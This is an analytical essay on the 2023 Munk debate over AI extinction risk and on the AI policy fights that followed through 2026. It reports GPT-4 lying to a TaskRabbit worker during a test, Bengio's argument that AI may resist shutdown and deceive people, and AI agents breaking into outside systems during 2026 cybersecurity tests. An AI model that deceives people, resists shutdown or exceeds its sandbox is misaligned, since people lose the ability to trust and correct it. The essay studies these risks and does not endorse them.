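Mitchell found only one route to extinction plausible, deliberate misuse, and she did not think AI gave bad actors a uniquely powerful weapon. She expected AI to magnify disinformation and bias and perhaps to disrupt economies, but she argued that societies have many layers of institutions and technology that protect them against sudden shocks. This argument is a reasonable answer to the danger of a single attack, but it is weaker against a gradual loss of control in which the institutions themselves hand their decisions to AI. When Griffiths raised that possibility,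 Mitchell replied that AI would not become capable and autonomous enough in the near future, so her case on this point depended on her timeline. She also argued in the debate that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

Mitchell's best example of hype was a New York Times report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker by claiming to be visually impaired. She looked into the test and found that a person had guided the model with prompts. That person suggested using TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and typed everything in because GPT-4 could not access the web.

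The record published by the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, supports Mitchell on the main point, because the prompt told the model to hire a human. The model wrote the job description, which offered $20, and lied in a later step. Retellings tend to leave out the help the model received. *Modern-day Ghost Stories* quotes one in which the model "was able to hire a human through TaskRabbit" and then lied about it.

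Mitchell was right that the test did not show GPT-4 acting on its own. But the need for a human helper was a limitation of the systems of early 2023, and developers have since built agents that use the web without one.

Mitchell has changed her mind about what AI can do but kept her view of agency. In September 2025 she criticized the columnist Thomas Friedman for warning of an approaching superintelligence. According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she thought training data could explain his examples, such as chatbots that pursue hidden agendas. She may well be right about the source, but a system that learned deception from human writing can still deceive people.

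In 2026 Mitchell wrote in The Yale Review that an LLM has no "self-generated desires or motivations" and that its abilities are "jagged", meaning that it excels at some problems and does surprisingly poorly on similar ones. Some of her evidence is old, such as GPT-4's weak results on programming problems published after its training data ended. She also told Quanta Magazine that she "never would've dreamed" that training on human language and images could take AI this far, and she called the solution to the unit distance problem creative. Her surprise is a reason to distrust long timelines, just as Minsky's mistake is a good reason to distrust short ones. Byrnes had similarly argued after the debate that nobody should be 99% sure that a particular AI advance is more than thirty years away.

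### Bengio and Tegmark

Bengio answered LeCun's claim about dominance by arguing that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, even without an evolved drive. To survive, it may need to control its environment, including people, and it may try to please or fool them. He thought Russell's problem, the gap between what we ask for and what we want, could lead to the same behavior.

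Not every AI will act this way. A program that books a flight has little to gain from resisting shutdown. The danger grows as systems plan further ahead and have more freedom to act.

Bengio put more weight on human misuse. He thought it "almost certain" that once powerful AI was easy to obtain, someone malicious or misguided would give it instructions that could lead to a major catastrophe. He did not claim to know when this would be possible, but said work on the problem should start whether the danger was three years away or thirty, because governments had taken decades to do very little about climate change.

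He did not consider GPT-4 dangerous by itself. It lacked what he called System 2, the slow thinking people use to check their ideas before acting. He guessed that researchers might need only a few years, or perhaps decades, to add what was missing. By March 2025 Mitchell had published a post called "AI learns to reason (or does it?)", so the shorter guess now looks better.

Bengio also mentioned a figure of 10% to 50% during the debate, which at least one account reported as the probability of an existential catastrophe. He later explained that the figure was an estimate for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a research workshop.

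Tegmark described three ways in which AI could wipe people out. In one, an AI destroys humanity as a by-product of pursuing another goal, as people have done to other species. In another, an obedient AI belongs to someone like a mass shooter, who tells it to kill as many people as possible.

The remaining possibility is competition, which he thought the most obvious and the least discussed. If AI does every job better than people, companies that keep human workers lose to companies that replace them. The same pressure then applies to chief executives, generals and governments. People end up without control or economic value, even if nobody makes a mistake or wishes anyone harm.

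This is also the best reply to LeCun's assurance that people won't build dangerous machines, because each company or country may judge that falling behind is more dangerous. Tegmark was vague about the last step, from being useless to being extinct, saying only that it was "pretty obvious that that could end badly". Tim Scarfe and David Foster, discussing the debate on the podcast MLST, complained more generally that he had not given a credible mechanism for extinction.

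Tegmark's timeline was also too short, at least in the interview. He said many people expected superhuman intelligence, which he defined as AI that is better than people at all jobs, within two years or even by the following year. No AI met that definition by June 2025.

### Different answers to different questions

LeCun and Mitchell were on the same team, but they disagreed about how near human-level AI was, and LeCun's view was closer to their opponents' than to Mitchell's.

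| Speaker | When might AI match or exceed people? | Could people lose control of it? | Could misuse be an existential threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Perhaps in 5 to 20 years, but not with LLMs | No, engineers will make it subservient | No, well-meaning people will have stronger AI |
| Mitchell | Not in the foreseeable future | No, it has no desires of its own | Unlikely, because societies are resilient |
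| Bengio | Perhaps in 5 to 20 years | Yes, if it seeks to preserve itself | Yes |
| Tegmark | Perhaps in 5 to 20 years, possibly much sooner | Yes, through conflicting goals or competition | Yes |

Byrnes, who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, thought the two sides often talked past each other. He compared the problem to fire. Fires rarely spread through a modern city, so an outside observer can say that they are not a huge problem in practice. But they rarely spread partly because the fire chief has to treat them as extremely serious. LeCun was predicting that engineers would solve the safety problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the problem existed so that someone would solve it.

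The resolution also did not mention LLMs or set a date, though all four speakers discussed both. Byrnes wrote that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. On that reading, Mitchell could be right about the timeline and still lose the argument. The analogy is a little unfair to her, because astronomers would know the meteor's path, whereas she thought the claims about AI lacked comparable evidence. Byrnes also complained that the speakers kept drifting from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it. Someone can believe in the risk and oppose a pause, and he was weakly against banning large training runs.

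### What the vote can show

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the resolution and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organizers collected the second vote by email. An early report gave the second vote as 61% to 39%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official result as a 3-point swing to the skeptics, who won because the side that gains votes wins. That swing implies that about 64% still supported the resolution.

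Munk Debates (2023) said in a notice that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but that figure is the net swing, which doesn't show how many people changed their minds. The net swing would have been the same if 20 percent had moved toward the skeptics and 17 percent the other way.

A swing this small could easily be chance. When about two-thirds of people support something, a 3-point difference between two independent polls is statistically significant by the usual threshold only if each poll has roughly 1,900 voters. With each person's two ballots linked, about 420 voters would have been enough if one in ten had switched.

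More voters would not have removed the bias from who answered the email. If nobody had changed their mind, but 50% of the skeptics and only 44% of the others had replied, the second vote would have come out at 64% to 36%, a 3-point swing caused entirely by the difference in reply rates.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) did link each respondent's answers from before and after the event. At the event, held at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, gave a talk, and Greg Kestin raised counterarguments in a conversation. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match both surveys for 89 of them. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them.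 Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

This study is better evidence than the Toronto vote that an event changed minds, but it is poor evidence about which side has the better arguments. Soares, the speaker, coauthored the study, nobody appeared on stage to argue the opposite case at length, and half the audience is missing from the results. People who had just heard him may also have felt some pressure to agree.

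Neither audience represents the public. Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll from July 2023 in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. That is close to the 67% in Toronto, but the statement is easier to agree with, because someone can think a danger unlikely and still want governments to work on it. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. Taylor reported that 42% of 119 chief executives at a Yale summit in June 2023 thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, while the other 58% were not worried.

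## How the arguments entered the fights over AI law, October 2023 to December 2026

Governments began writing rules for the most capable AI models in the autumn of 2023. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and two days later Britain opened the first international AI Safety Summit. People who had attacked the extinction warnings that summer used the same arguments against particular laws, and over the next three years some gained direct access to the White House.

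### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023. It is broader and angrier than his June essay. He calls for accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and says that society has suffered a "demoralization campaign" against technology for six decades. His list of names for this campaign starts with "existential risk" but also includes "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", so it covers the work of people like Bender and Gebru, who thought the extinction warnings were hype.

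Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them "is a form of murder". He counts the people faster AI would save but not the people it might kill. Suppose a year's delay would lead to a million deaths but would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people. On average, the delay saves lives if it lowers that chance by more than one in 8,000. Andreessen presumably thinks the delay wouldn't lower it at all, but that is what the two sides disagree about, and the manifesto gives no new argument for his view.

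Andreessen also says that techno-optimism is "not a political philosophy". Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disagreed, and the manifesto seems clearly political, since it names socialism, central planning and bureaucracy as enemies.

### Ng and LeCun accuse the companies

Two weeks later Ng told The Australian Financial Review that some large tech companies did not want to compete with open-source AI, and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Business Insider quoted him as saying the fear had become "a weapon for lobbyists". He supported "thoughtful regulation", according to SiliconANGLE (2023), but he called licensing AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea".

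Hinton replied on X that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit Ng's "conspiracy theory". Ng answered that he had not alleged a conspiracy and considered Hinton sincere, but thought his arguments did more harm than good. Ng's case against licensing required only that lobbyists were using the fear, which could be true even if Hinton was sincere.

In a post that Futurism quotes, LeCun wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were doing "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". The Decoder reported that he also accused Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and told Hinton, Bengio and Russell that their "fear-mongering" gave the lobbyists ammunition. In LeCun's view, the real catastrophe would be a few companies controlling AI.

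Meta, LeCun's employer, was lobbying too. It gave away its Llama models and would have lost a great deal from a rule against open weights. In December 2023 it joined IBM in launching the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open development. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) described tech leaders on both sides as calling for regulation while lobbying hard for rules that favored them.

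The dispute reached governments through open letters. On 31 October LeCun and Ng signed a statement, published by the nonprofit Mozilla, that called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think only tight proprietary control of AI could protect the public. A few days later Andreessen, LeCun and others wrote to Biden that his order defined the models it covered too broadly and could hurt small companies and open-source developers.

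The order was milder than the letter suggests. It required companies to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and to share their safety test results, but nobody needed permission to build or release anything. It also directed the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. In July 2024 the department recommended monitoring them rather than restricting them, so the defenders of openness got most of what they wanted from Biden's administration.

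### California's SB 1047

The biggest fight of 2024 was over SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February. Its final version covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered substantial modifications of such models that cost more than $10 million.

Under the bill, a developer had to secure a covered model against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down before training it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially help someone cause a "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. It could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026. For a first serious violation,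 the state could seek up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, or up to $10 million for a $100 million run. The bill did not require a license.

Ng objected that the bill regulated a technology instead of its applications. He argued that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and nobody holds the maker of the motor responsible for the bomb. The comparison works for most uses of AI, where the danger depends on what someone builds around the model, but less well for the harms in the bill. A bomb maker can easily buy a motor elsewhere, but a sufficiently capable model could supply the expertise that an amateur lacks.

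LeCun warned that making developers liable for what others did with their technology would end the distribution of open models, and he blamed the bill on an "illusion" of existential risk. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it, arguing that its standards were vague and would deter startups. The $100 million threshold exempted nearly every startup, but the firm had a reasonable reply. Many startups build on open models that Meta and others pay to train, so they would suffer if Meta stopped releasing its models, even if the law didn't apply to them.

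Wiener amended the bill in response. The shutdown rule applied only to copies the developer controlled, and a company that spent more than $10 million modifying someone else's model became responsible for the result. A developer still had to consider what others might do with a model after release, and anyone who downloads the weights can train the safeguards away.

Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig supported the bill in a joint letter, calling it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They pointed out that companies had already voluntarily promised to do most of what it required. Hinton called its approach "very sensible".

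The companies' positions on SB 1047 did not fit Ng's and LeCun's accusations. If OpenAI and Google had been spreading fear to obtain rules that burdened their competitors, the bill was a chance to get them, but both companies opposed it, as did Meta. Anthropic had asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company that fights the rules on offer is not a good example of regulatory capture. One can still argue that OpenAI wanted a federal license that it could help design, not a state law with audits and penalties, but that is a more complicated theory.

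Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, as LeCun and Andreessen had wanted, though they had not persuaded him that the danger was imaginary. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than on whether they were used in high-risk settings, which is close to Ng's argument. But he also wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous, which is an argument for covering more models, and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

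A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it drops the audits and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

### "Little tech" and Donald Trump

In July 2024, while California debated the bill, Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz published "The Little Tech Agenda". They wrote that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to startups, which they call "little tech". They promised to support politicians of either party who defended startups, and later that month they endorsed Trump.

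AI was only one of their reasons; they also complained about cryptocurrency regulation and Biden's tax proposals. The New York Times attributed Andreessen's switch to Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires, according to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. In December 2023, seven months before the endorsement, Trump had promised to cancel Biden's AI order.

He kept the promise on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also said that when a big incumbent asks for safety rules, the government should ask whether they would benefit the public or the incumbent. This was the regulatory-capture argument, and it was now official policy. Vance was a former venture capitalist, and Andreessen had invested in his firm.

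### The attempt to stop the states

With Biden's order gone, most American AI rules came from the states, and the industry's allies in Congress tried to block them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

The margin overstates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed just before the vote and even Ted Cruz, who had championed the provision, voted to drop it. Still, the compromise had collapsed for lack of support. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to remove the provision, wanted to protect children and musicians from AI, and many state officials objected to losing their powers. These concerns, more than fear of extinction, defeated the industry, and they were the kind that the critics of 2023 who emphasized present harms had wanted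 lawmakers to address.

After another attempt to curb state AI laws failed in Congress, Trump signed an executive order against them on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge the laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so it achieved less than the House provision would have.

The industry also prepared for the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged by backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supported candidates who favor AI safeguards. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that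 David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI czar, approved of an operation worth more than $100 million to punish candidates who favored tougher regulation.

OpenAI's president and Andreessen, whose 2023 essay had cast companies like OpenAI as possible "bootleggers" who would profit from regulation, were funding the same campaign against it. Anthropic's spending fits that accusation better because it backed candidates who favored regulation, but that regulation would also apply to Anthropic.

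### Washington restricts a model

The federal government changed direction in the spring of 2026. The capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House, which in May considered having the government review frontier models for 90 days before release. Trump postponed signing a broader order on 21 May, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other industry leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on 2 June asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days for review. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the text expressly disclaims any intent to create a licensing regime.

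Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, and that the company had to disable both models for everyone. The department lifted the directive on 30 June. In *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Chatham House called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut safety and governance around the world.

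In a post quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, LeCun blamed the episode on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and added, "One reaps what one sows". Ng likewise thought that when a company markets its product as dangerous, the government is more likely to believe it. They may be right that the warnings made officials more ready to act. But Anthropic lost its best products for more than two weeks while its competitors kept selling theirs, so if the warnings were a scheme to win protection from competitors, it failed badly.

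Andreessen kept to his general theme in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), where he considers regulation and policy choices bigger barriers to progress than the technology itself. In April he had said that change would come more slowly than either utopians or doomers expected, because eight billion people adopt new things messily (a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs*, 2026). That view is more cautious than the manifesto, which announced an "intelligence takeoff" to "unimagined heights".

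### The companies ask to slow down

In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and a Chinese company released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed near the frontier. Industry leaders responded with rival plans, which Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists. Jensen Huang of Nvidia organized a letter supporting open weights, and Amodei called for mandatory safety testing. More than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development if it began to escape human control.

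In signing Huang's letter, OpenAI and Google defended open models, at least in writing. Three years earlier, LeCun had accused the heads of both companies' AI labs of trying to regulate such models out of existence.

In September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, several chief executives called for a slower pace. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested a commercial reason, which was that spending billions in a race to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. That may well be part of the reason. Huang, who wanted everyone to go as fast as they could, also had a commercial interest, because he sells the chips they would use. Commercial interest explains the employees' petition less easily, because many of them own shares whose value depends on growth, though a slowdown could also protect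 their employers' lead.

Trump told Huang on 14 September that "the whole thing is a hoax". His officials attacked effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose regulation would handicap America against its rivals. China likewise suspected that a slowdown would help its rival. It called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

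On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a safety agreement with six AI companies. The White House Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord includes audits but no licensing or pause, which is roughly what Ng had proposed in April 2023.

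LeCun did not change his view. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he said the escaped agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the companies had put them in leaky, badly designed sandboxes. His criticism of the companies is fair, but an AI that breaks into another company while following its instructions is also a small example of the problem Russell and Bengio had described.

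LeCun also called Amodei "completely deluded" and described talk of AI killing everyone as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". In 2023 he had accused Amodei of using fear to capture regulators. Amodei could be deluded and still lobby, but if the fear is sincere and bad for business, the claim that companies spread it for profit has little support left.

### Influence or coincidence

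The clearest evidence that the critics changed policy is the order of June 2026, in which a 90-day review became a voluntary 30-day one after Sacks and industry leaders objected. Andreessen also sits on the president's science council, which Sacks co-chairs. But Basu reports that the objectors won by arguing that three months was an eternity in AI and that China would catch up, which someone who fully believed in existential risk could also have argued.

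Official speeches that repeat the 2023 arguments are weaker evidence of influence. A politician who already opposes regulation will use whatever arguments are available, and Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order before Andreessen supported him. Fear of China also came earlier, since Biden restricted exports of advanced chips to the country in October 2022, eight months before Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

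Lobbying money probably mattered, but it did not save the ban on state laws. Election results are a poor measure of its influence, because committees often back candidates who would have won anyway. In June 2026, when the critics had better access to the White House than ever, the administration restricted Anthropic's models. The models' capabilities explain that decision better than lobbying money does.

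Party politics may have the most lasting influence. Basu found that people inside the AI labs feared warnings about catastrophe would come to be seen as opposition to Trump. In 2023, by contrast, senators from both parties were sympathetic when Altman asked for regulation, and Hinton and Ng could still publish a friendly conversation about what they agreed on.
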